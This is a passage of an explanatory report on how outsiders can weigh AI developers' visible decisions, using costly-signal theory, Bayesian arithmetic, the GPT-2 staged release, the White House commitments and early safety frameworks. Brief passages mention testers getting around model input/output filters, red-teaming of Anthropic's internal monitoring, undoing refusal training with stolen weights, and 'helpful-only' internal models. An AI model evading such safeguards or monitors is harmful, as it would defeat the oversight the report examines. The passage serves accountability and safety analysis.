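# How AI developers' visible decisions shape public debate about AI risk

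## What outsiders can see of an AI developer, and how to weigh it

Public debate about AI risk is the argument over whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, how soon, and what companies and governments should do about it. The harms include helping people build weapons or break into computer networks, accidents in systems that many people rely on, and the loss of human control over systems that pursue goals nobody intended. A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models, and outsiders see little of how they do it. To judge whether a developer is careful, outsiders have to reason from its visible acts, such as releasing a model or holding it back, publishing or rewriting a safety policy, or admitting that something went wrong. An act that outsiders can see and date is an observable decision.

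For a long time the debate about AI risk relied mostly on arguments about systems that did not yet exist, and people still make such arguments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) starts from the possibility that the United States acquires AI far more powerful than anything its rivals have. Rival governments might then fear for their countries' survival and attack first. Patell and Guest acknowledge how speculative these capabilities are. Readers can check whether the reasoning is consistent, but they have no actual event to compare it with.

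When a developer's decision is public and dated, most of the difficulty in weighing it lies in working out what it is evidence of. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023, and reported that it had first spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. A reader can ask what the company did in those months, what it gave up by waiting, and whether a less careful company would have waited too. The answers are not obvious. OpenAI presented the six months as time spent on safety, while *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites them as a case of a company keeping its developments to itself. Both readings fit the facts, so knowing about the delay does not settle the argument.

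### The kinds of evidence

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and sets out what it will do if a model has them. It is mostly a promise about future conduct. A system card is a report on one model: the document that a developer publishes with the model, covering its tests, known risks and safeguards. Much of a system card consists of results from model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers run many of these themselves and invite outside bodies to run others. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, gave the British and American governments' AI testing institutes non-public versions of the filters that screen their models' inputs and outputs. The testers found ways around the filters, and the companies used the findings to strengthen them, according to Charnock, Moreno and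 colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

It is harder for a developer to misrepresent whether it has released a model than to write a misleading document. In a staged release, the developer publishes progressively larger versions of a model, with time between them to study the effects. In a restricted release, it gives the model only to selected users. Anyone can confirm whether a model is on sale, but it is harder to tell why a company has held one back, since the model may be dangerous, be unfinished, or cost too much to run.

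An incident disclosure is a public account of a case in which a model or a company's safeguards failed. It may come from the company, a victim or a journalist. New laws also require some reporting to the authorities, which is not the same as telling the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the rules as of January 2026 and found reporting deadlines of 15 days in California's SB 53 and 72 hours in New York's RAISE Act.

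Employees and other insiders can contradict a company's account of itself from direct knowledge. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has said that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT and learned of it on Twitter, according to a forum summary of her remarks, *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*. Outsiders could not have discovered this from a system card. But it is one participant's account of a bitter dispute, and she said that she could not share all of her examples. Insiders also take risks when they speak, and the law protects them unevenly. Kwon and Casper found whistleblower protections for some employees in the California law and none in the New York law.

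### What stays inside the company

The largest gap in this record concerns models that a company uses itself, before or instead of releasing them. Kwon and Casper call this internal deployment, meaning that the system is operating and producing value only within the organisation that built it. Customers complain about a released model, researchers probe it, and journalists and competitors watch it, but a model used only by a company's own staff gets none of this attention, and outsiders learn of it when the company chooses to tell them.

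A developer's internal model may also differ from its public one in ways that matter for safety. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that a company can let an internal system read its private code, write experimental code or launch training runs. A system card for the public version may therefore describe a more restricted system than the one the company uses internally. Charnock and colleagues define internal use more broadly, to include any model that does privileged work within a developer, such as building or testing the next model, even if customers can buy the same model. Under that definition, the riskiest use of a publicly available model may be hidden from outsiders.

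Developers ordinarily use their models internally before releasing them. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated 2026) gives three more apparent cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and notes that some models may never leave the company.

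In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views*, 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of doing AI research. Ten expected companies to keep them internal and four expected public release, though these are forecasts from a small group. Participants also named reasons such models might become public anyway, including the need to earn money, leaks, and a culture of boasting about capabilities. One participant expected the developer to keep its best model and sell a cheaper one trained to imitate it. Outsiders would then be studying the imitation and might mistake it for the state of the art.

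So far, the law fills little of the gap. The California and New York statutes both cover internal use and call for quarterly summaries of it, but Kwon and Casper found that the summaries are confidential and need not contain the underlying test data, and that neither law sets up an independent check. For comparison, they mention nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data. Outsiders see only part of an AI developer's conduct, and the developer chooses most of what they see.

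### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when it is equally easy to make whether or not it is true. For example, a careless company can publish "Safety is our highest priority" as easily as a careful one, so readers should learn nothing from it. A costly signal is a statement or act that is informative because the sender gives something up for it, or would lose something by going back on it.

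A large sacrifice is evidence that a developer is careful only if careless developers are less willing to make it than careful ones. An advertising campaign about safety may be expensive, for example, but a careless company with the same budget could buy the same campaign.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the idea to AI. CSET wrote it mainly for governments that want to read one another's intentions, but one case study covers companies releasing language models, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The report distinguishes four mechanisms by when the sender pays and whether the sender can get the money back.

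- *Tying hands.* The sender makes a public commitment and pays only if it goes back on it. CSET's examples include a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. A developer that skips the promised test loses reputation, provided that somebody notices.
- *Sunk costs.* The sender pays at the outset and cannot recover the money, whatever it does later. CSET cites large investments in facilities for testing AI systems.
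- *Installment costs.* The sender commits itself to payments that fall due in the future. Examples are continuing verification of AI systems, and accounting tools that track how data centres use their AI chips. If the sender stops paying, the signal stops too.
- *Reducible costs.* The sender pays up front but can offset the expense over time, depending on what it does next. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, meaning models whose inner workings people can examine and understand. A developer might earn that investment back if the understanding makes its products more dependable.

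Most of what AI developers offer the public falls under tying hands, so the weaknesses of that mechanism matter. Patell and Guest describe two for governments, and both apply fairly directly to companies. First, the penalty for breaking a promise has to exceed the gain, and the gain can grow. A promise to hold back dangerous models is easy to keep until the company has one and a competitor is about to release something similar. A careless developer could make the promise early, get credit for it, and drop it when the stakes rise. Second, the sender can change. Executives leave or change their minds, so a promise that was sincere when the company made it may come to bind people who don't believe in it.

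Companies also send signals unintentionally. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) treats anything a developer visibly does or fails to do as a possible signal, and asks how hard it would be to send each signal without the conduct it is supposed to indicate. She also argues that developers can send some signals without changing their behaviour much, while more demanding signals may be incompatible with staying competitive. If that is right, the most informative acts will be rare, and observers will mostly be weighing weak evidence.

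### How far one act should move a belief

Invented numbers can illustrate the difference between weak and strong evidence. Suppose an observer has no idea whether a certain developer is careful and puts the chance at 50%. Suppose also that 90% of careful developers and 80% of careless ones publish a safety policy, while 30% of careful developers and 5% of careless ones accept a costly delay to a product.

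In a hypothetical group of 200 developers, half are careful. Ninety careful developers and 80 careless ones publish policies, so 90 of the 170 that publish, or 53%, are careful. Thirty careful developers and 5 careless ones have delays, so 30 of those 35, or 86%, are careful. We can use the same arithmetic to find how *not* seeing each act affects the chance that a developer is careful.

| Invented example, starting from 50% | Careful developers who do it | Careless developers who do it | Chance of "careful" if the developer does it | Chance of "careful" if it does not |
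|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety policy | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Accepts a costly delay | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The odds that a developer is careful, after seeing what it did, equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the rate at which careful developers do the same thing to the rate at which careless ones do. That ratio is 90 to 80 for the policy, barely more than one, and 30 to 5 for the delay, or six. The delay is stronger evidence of care because careless developers rarely accept one, even though careful developers publish policies three times as often as they accept delays.

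Nobody knows how often careless developers delay. Companies postpone products because of bugs or chip shortages, and some critics suspect that withholding a model is good publicity because it makes the model sound powerful. If 20% of careless developers would delay for such reasons, rather than 5%, a delay would raise the observer's estimate to only 60%. At 30%, it would not raise the estimate at all. People who disagree about whether a company is being cautious or marketing itself are often disagreeing about this rate, though they seldom say so.

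The figures can also change over time. When few companies had safety policies, publishing one may have distinguished a developer from its peers. Once a law requires every large developer to publish a framework, as California's now does, having one no longer distinguishes them, and observers have to look at its contents.

### When silence counts as bad news

In the invented example, a missing policy lowers the estimate to 33%, a much bigger change than the three points a published policy adds. Economists have a stronger version of this idea, called unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that under certain conditions buyers should assume the worst about anything a seller withholds, and that sellers, expecting this, will disclose everything.

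Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each seller can either prove its quality or stay silent. If everyone stays silent, buyers expect the average, which is 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 do better by disclosing. Buyers then know that the silent sellers have a 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so sellers with a 3 disclose too. The average among the remaining silent sellers falls to 1.5, which gives those with a 2 a reason to disclose. Only sellers with a 1 are still silent, so buyers can infer their quality from their silence.

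If Milgrom's argument held for AI developers, outsiders could treat an unreported safety test as a bad result. But AI developers meet its conditions badly. The argument requires that communication costs nothing, that the audience can detect withholding, and that the seller can conceal facts but not misreport them. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that in real markets the last condition depends on strong laws against fraud.

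A careful developer may have good reasons to say little. Charnock and colleagues, who want companies to reveal much more about internal models, concede that details of computing budgets or model families can expose research strategy to competitors, and that details of safeguards can help attackers evade them. Outsiders often cannot verify what a company does say, because they have no access to the model. They also cannot always tell when a company is withholding something, because they may not know that a model or a test result exists. A developer can also avoid having a result to disclose by not running the test. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) lists this among the known reasons why unravelling fails, along with the fact that publishing good news now makes later silence harder to explain.

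Unravelling also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. *Silence is Safest* (Philip Bond and Yao Zeng, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) showed that a sender who dislikes risk and does not know what its audience wants may find silence the safest choice. In their model, senders disclose middling information and withhold extreme information. AI developers face a similar problem when a model scores very high on a test of hacking ability, because an investor may see a valuable product where a regulator sees a threat, and both will read the same system card.

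Even when all the conditions hold, people do not conclude that silence means the worst. Jin and colleagues ran the five-quality game in a laboratory, with 212 students playing 45 rounds each. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or stayed silent. The other guessed the number, and the sender earned more when the guess was higher. Senders with a 4 or a 5 nearly always reported, but those with a 2 did so only 41% of the time. Their silence was reasonable because receivers were too trusting. When senders stayed silent, the average guess was 2.02, while the average secret number was 1.58, so a sender with a 2 lost almost nothing by hiding it.

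Another result from the game may be relevant to public debate about AI, though the two settings are very different. Telling players the average of the numbers that senders had reported did not improve their guesses. Showing them how often senders reported each number did, and senders then disclosed more. By analogy, people who read more of what developers publish may still be too trusting about what developers leave out. A record of which developers report what would probably help more.

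### Four questions to ask of any case

To weigh a decision, outsiders can ask what the developer gave up, such as money, time, customers or reputation, and whether a careless developer would have given it up too. By waiting six months to release GPT-4, OpenAI gave up whatever it would have earned from the model in that time, which depends on how close to ready the model was when the six months began.

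Anyone can check a release date, but Brundage sets a much higher standard for a developer's statements about its tests, its precautions and the uses of its technology. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, he writes that outsiders should have high confidence that these statements are complete as well as accurate. One of his worries is that a company could deceive its auditors by choosing which model to show them. Outsiders can check more when they have access to a developer's systems. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found several new vulnerabilities when he spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, Charnock and colleagues report.

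How much weight evidence about an AI developer deserves depends partly on who chose to make it public. A result that a company picked for publication deserves less weight than the same result from a tester who was free to publish any finding. An embarrassing fact that a company volunteers usually deserves more weight, but in this industry an alarming fact about a model can also be a boast.

A vague promise doesn't constrain a company, because nobody can catch the company breaking it. A useful promise names the test, the result that would trigger action, and the action. OpenAI's account of GPT-4 gives a specific period, six months, but "iteration" can cover ordinary product work as easily as safety work, and readers can't tell from the phrase how the months were divided between them.

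## OpenAI holds back GPT-2, 2019

In early 2019, AI researchers normally published a new model along with the paper describing it, so that others could check the work and build on it. OpenAI departed from this practice with GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. Given an opening line or two, GPT-2 could continue for several paragraphs and mostly make sense. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. On 14 February, OpenAI published a paper, some sample texts and a version less than a tenth of that size, but withheld the larger versions.

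In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced the decision to hold back GPT-2, OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. It called the decision an experiment, added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model. People often remember OpenAI calling GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but that phrase does not appear in the post. OpenAI had made a tentative judgement about how people might use GPT-2, which the headline version turned into a flat statement about the model.

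### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months and did not set out a sequence of releases. It first called the plan a staged release in May, when it published the second model. The sizes below are OpenAI's later figures, which differ slightly from its original ones.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper, sample texts, code for generating text |
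| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of a report on the release, a template for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners learned between releases.

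OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, which OpenAI attributed to press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May and the people involved showed little technical understanding. By November OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code for doing so and no actual cases. Solaiman and colleagues concede that highly skilled groups, such as those working for governments, are much harder to observe, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. The monitoring was therefore decent at detecting misuse by amateurs but poor at detecting it by the groups best equipped to run a disinformation campaign.

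Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text. In their first study, GPT-2 continued a real *New York Times* article and a person picked the most readable results. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. Stories from the two larger models scored around 75%, statistically similar to real articles. However, OpenAI also reported in August that one group of readers had rated GPT-2's text credible 72% of the time and real articles 83% of the time.

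Picking the best outputs makes a model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study with 300 stories per model and no human selection. Average credibility rose from 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter model to 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model, though the difference between the two larger models was not statistically significant. Readers often explained away the mistakes they noticed, so an inaccurate story could still be believable.

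OpenAI said that the small final difference made it more inclined to release the full model, since anyone could already download one that was nearly as convincing. This is reasonable, but it only compares each release with the one before. The August release brought a larger increase, 0.65 points compared with 0.19 for the full model, and Kreps and McCain's second study is dated October, after that release. If a developer only compares each model with its own previous release, small increases can add up to a large one.

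Text from the larger models was harder to detect. When GPT-2 chose its words without restrictions, OpenAI's simple detector was right 88% of the time on the smallest model and 74% on the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. The stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest. Even that accuracy could produce more false alarms than correct detections, because people write most text online. If 100 of 10,000 posts were machine-written and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch 95 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

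Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing. These models produced propaganda that mostly kept to the ideology of its sources. An existing detector missed most of it, though the sample was small.

These results do not clearly support release. Readers believed the text, extremists could have adapted the model, and detectors were not good enough to rely on. OpenAI released the full model because it had seen little misuse and many beneficial uses, and because withholding it no longer prevented others from getting the same capability.

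### A rehearsal or a publicity stunt

Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, gives the fullest account of the dispute. He conducted 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021, about GPT-2 and some later episodes, and gave pseudonyms to most of the people he quotes.

One of them, a senior member of OpenAI whom he calls Cameron, said that staff had grown more worried as they played with the model during 2018. Some colleagues told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. But Cameron also described the decision as "a symbolic thing". He expected progress to speed up, and thought that researchers would not be ready when it mattered unless they started changing their publication habits while it still seemed like a joke. In January 2019 Google researchers published a post that mentioned generating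 long, realistic articles, and OpenAI wanted to frame the subject before others did.

At least one insider says that OpenAI was worried about misuse and was also making a point. This is a participant's recollection, but it fits the February post, in which OpenAI said it hoped its experiment would serve as a case study.

Some outsiders accepted OpenAI's argument. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied to people who compared GPT-2 to Photoshop that fake media had never been so easy to generate, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The Gradient also published the opposite view in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, which described the announcement as the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement,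 made a case for release, though its author was undecided and took that side mainly because it had received little thoughtful input.

Many researchers doubted that GPT-2 was new enough to be especially dangerous. It beat the previous record by 0.8 points on one standard test of predicting words in Wikipedia articles, and a researcher joked on Twitter that this must be what made it dangerous. Others objected that OpenAI had briefed journalists before researchers could examine the model. They suspected OpenAI of seeking attention and investment, at a time when it was moving away from being a non-profit and raising capital.

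Shevlane has a good explanation of why people reacted so badly to the warning. Researchers compete for credit, and they earn it for a powerful new capability whether or not it is also a risk. A lab that warns that its model does something new and dangerous is therefore also claiming an achievement. OpenAI's warning would have sounded like a boast to its rivals even if everyone at the company had been sincere.

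The most substantive objection was that withholding the model stopped researchers from studying it. Rowan Zellers, who led a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, thought that not releasing it was the biggest danger, because researchers would then have no defence ready when somebody hostile built a better model. Another of Shevlane's interviewees called this kind of argument motivated reasoning. He said that giving everyone early nuclear technology would not have produced great defences against nuclear weapons.

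OpenAI gave a few outsiders access on its own terms, and by August it had four partner institutions. Its standard agreement required partners to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They could not publish without OpenAI's approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. Zellers recalled that OpenAI offered his group a demonstration of a smaller version but not the model itself, so the group built its own.

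### The copies

Zellers's team published that model, Grover, in late May. It specialised in fake news, and readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. Like OpenAI, the team withheld the largest version from the public, but gave it to researchers who asked by email.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used around $43,000 worth of computing power, which Google gave him for free. OpenAI staff called him and explained the risks in more detail, but he still leaned towards publishing. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the long-term dangers of AI, told him that the direct harm from GPT-2 would probably be small, and that what mattered was whether AI labs could take their time over a release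 without others undercutting them. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept his model private, though it turned out to be much worse than GPT-2.

On 22 August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a close copy of the full GPT-2. They had used $500,000 worth of free computing power from Google, most of it on failed variations, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do the same for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that was easier to steer. Shevlane estimated that OpenAI's decision kept malicious actors from getting a model like the full GPT-2 for about four to seven months.

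By the time OpenAI released the full model in November, a determined person could already get a comparable one elsewhere. For about the last two months, the staged release had served only as practice. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its schedule to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process".

The rehearsal had some success. Hugging Face, a company that supported open publication, kept its largest models private until OpenAI had released its own. AI21, an Israeli company, did the same, even though it thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news. The chip maker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the model, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad press. This restraint suggests that one developer's visible decision can change what its peers feel able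 to do. It is weak evidence that the companies thought GPT-2 was dangerous, because their reasons for cooperating included courtesy and public relations.

### What the decision was evidence of

OpenAI gave up little money by withholding GPT-2, because it sold no product until 2020. Anthropic, by contrast, had a large business to consider when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. OpenAI did give up goodwill among researchers, and Cameron said that the company had expected a bad reaction. A careless lab would probably have followed custom and released everything, so the decision was some evidence of caution. But a lab that wanted attention might have done the same, and Leahy said that withholding the model had made it a "myth". The evidence was far too weak to convince anyone who already suspected a stunt.

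Outsiders could easily confirm what OpenAI had released and when, but they could not test the full model. They had to judge it from samples that OpenAI acknowledged choosing by hand. Even the Cornell researchers used stories that OpenAI had generated for them. The copies eventually provided an independent check. They supported both OpenAI's claim that models of this kind could write convincing text and its critics' claim that other people could soon build one.

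OpenAI and its partners produced most of the evidence about misuse, and OpenAI decided when to publish its own. Its report is more believable because it included awkward results, such as the extremist propaganda and the weakness of OpenAI's detectors. The independent evidence came mainly from people who were annoyed at having no access to the model.

OpenAI kept its one firm promise, to revisit the decision in six months, but it never said what findings would lead it to release or withhold a model. In August, it said that the research on credibility had made it more cautious about releasing language models, and it released the 774-million-parameter model in the same post. In November, it cited further research by the same partners as a reason to release the full model. Both decisions may have been right, but outsiders could not have known in advance which findings would have stopped either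 release.

The lack of visible misuse did not settle the argument either, because we should expect little misuse both if GPT-2 was never dangerous and if it was dangerous but the delay gave people time to prepare. The most useful evidence comes from the period after 22 August, when anyone could download a close copy. By early November, OpenAI had still found no strong evidence of misuse. That counts against the idea that the full model would have done quick and obvious harm. It is much weaker evidence about skilled groups, which OpenAI could not monitor, or about slower effects.

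Some people saw the episode as a rehearsal for later models. Their view did not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, so evidence about its misuse could not prove them wrong. But the public had mostly heard a warning about fake news, and could judge it only by whether the fake news appeared.

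## From warnings to company promises, 2023 to 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people tried a language model, and the argument about AI risk moved from research circles into the news. Two public warnings followed in the first half of 2023.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, now more than 31,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and asked governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly.

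Critics could repeat this demand, but they could not accuse any company of breaking a promise, since none had promised to pause. The closest thing to a promise was OpenAI's statement, which the signatories quoted, that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signatories answered that this point had arrived. OpenAI had not specified a date or a capability, so it could disagree without breaking a commitment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Outsiders could not verify the claim about GPT-5, and a company that has just finished one large model may have ordinary reasons for not starting the next.

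The second warning, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. The Center wanted to make it common knowledge that many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and it succeeded. Having signed the statement, the heads of these three leading developers could no longer easily claim that their critics had invented the danger.

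But signing the warning required little of the executives and did not oblige them to do anything. In *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published the same day, the Los Angeles Times asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The signatures could not settle the question, because an executive could have signed out of fear or to make his product sound powerful.

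### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to try to provoke dangerous behaviour in their own models and let outsiders do the same, to share information about risks, and to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, help the public recognise AI-generated images and sound, publish what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

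The wording gave companies a lot of latitude. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that trailed GPT-4 could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own previous best. Neither version provided for penalties or inspectors, and people who wanted to know about companies' progress had to ask. In December 2024, 17 months after Amazon signed, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025) emailed the company to request a statement while preparing its own assessment.

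The most thorough check came from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its models' limitations or has a programme for detecting insider threats. They used only material the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

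| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 67% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% each |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% each |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
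| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The average score was a little over 50%. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise, because the companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on guarding their model weights, but they may have good reasons to keep quiet about how they do it. However, for each of the three security questions, at least one company had disclosed enough to meet it, so Wang and colleagues think the others could probably say more without helping thieves.

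Some of the high scores mean little too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of the sixteen make no such models and passed by default. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Every company reported what its models could do, information it would also use in advertising. Only Google and Inflection published enough to show that their trust and safety teams had real authority. OpenAI, the top scorer, failed the question on reporting limitations.

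We also can't tell from the scores what the companies would have done without the commitments. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments. Measuring the commitments' effect would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed.

*MIT Technology Review* contacted the first seven signatories after a year, and all but Inflection gave their side. The magazine found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and public reporting. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people defended the commitments as a good first step, faster and more flexible than legislation, and companies also expressed support for the approach.

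### How an if-then commitment works

A promise to test for risks is hard to break, because it doesn't specify what the company will do if the results are bad. From late 2023, leading developers began publishing more specific promises, known as if-then commitments. In these, a company says that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, it will delay release or development until certain protections are in place. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment works through one example. Its author helped develop the idea and had privately urged companies to adopt it, so the primer is a candid explanation by an advocate.

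The company first names a *tripwire capability*. The primer's example is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a chemical or biological one. Few people have the expertise to give such advice, but a model with that expertise might give it to anyone who asked.

The company then has to find out whether its model has the capability. Ideally, researchers would give determined novices some money, basic equipment and the model, and compare them with a control group that had only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run this experiment because it would involve producing and releasing real weapons. Researchers can set comparable laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play a future model over a chat service,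 see where novices most need help, and turn those exchanges into automated questions. Most tests in use in 2024 were simpler and consisted of questions about chemistry and biology.

Simple tests of this kind are much better at ruling the capability out than at confirming it. They are easier than the tripwire, so a model that does badly is probably a long way from it, but a model that does well may only have textbook knowledge. Poor prompting by the testers can also make a score too low, and answers in the training data can make it too high. A cautious company therefore leaves a buffer by acting when a model seems to be getting close to the tripwire.

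If the model has the capability, the company may release it only if determined people would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice from it. The company must also store the weights securely enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Both protections are necessary because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse. A company that can't provide both must not release or even keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

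People who expect such a model soon and people who never expect one can both accept this arrangement, since it requires the sceptics to do little more than run some tests. This makes agreement easier, but it also makes the promise a weak signal when a company makes it.

### The first safety frameworks

By mid-2024 three developers had published safety frameworks along these lines. The Carnegie Endowment compared them.

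| Framework | What triggers a response | What the company said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | A model reaches a higher "AI safety level", for example by substantially raising the risk of deliberate catastrophe | Strengthen security and misuse prevention, and pause deployment and development as needed |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | A model scores "high" or "critical" in one of four risk categories | Release only models that score "medium" or below after safeguards, and develop further only those that score "high" or below |
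| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, May 2024 | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Choose protections case by case, and if they are not ready, either put work on hold or add other protocols |

OpenAI's rule was the easiest to state, but it depended on the score after safeguards. An outsider checking it would have had to trust OpenAI's measurements of both the model's abilities and how well the safeguards worked. Anthropic's trigger relied on the word "substantially". Google DeepMind could have kept its promise without pausing anything, because it had reserved the option of adding other protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests.

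Each company also set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, even the best models of 2024 probably fell short of the tripwire. While that was true, a company that took its framework seriously and one that ignored it could look the same from outside. The companies could also change their frameworks, and later did.

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Unlike most earlier promises, this one had a deadline, so anyone could check whether a company had published a framework in time, though a published framework would not necessarily constrain the company.

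The companies' documents also did not make clear who would answer for harm. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents collected by July 2025, 25 each from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each site for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and coded the documents for what the companies discussed and how.

De and colleagues found that the companies wrote a lot about responsibility and spread it across many groups. The companies said that governments should provide guidance, users should not trust a model more than it deserves, and outside experts should collaborate. They were much less clear about who would face consequences if something went wrong. They welcomed regulation, but Anthropic wanted it to be "surgical", and Google recommended caution about changing liability law.

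The companies gave reasons for these positions in the same documents. Anthropic argued that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the rules needed to prevent catastrophes. Google warned that a bad liability law might blame the wrong people or even reduce safety. These are serious arguments, though a company that only wanted to avoid regulation could make them too. The study's findings also depend on interpreting language, and one researcher coded the full set. The study is decent evidence of how three companies present themselves, but not of whether they behave well.

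### A system card and a delayed chatbot

In October 2023 CSET published its report on costly signals, the source of the four mechanisms described earlier. The report's case study on companies compared OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude. Both companies were trying to go beyond general statements about safety.

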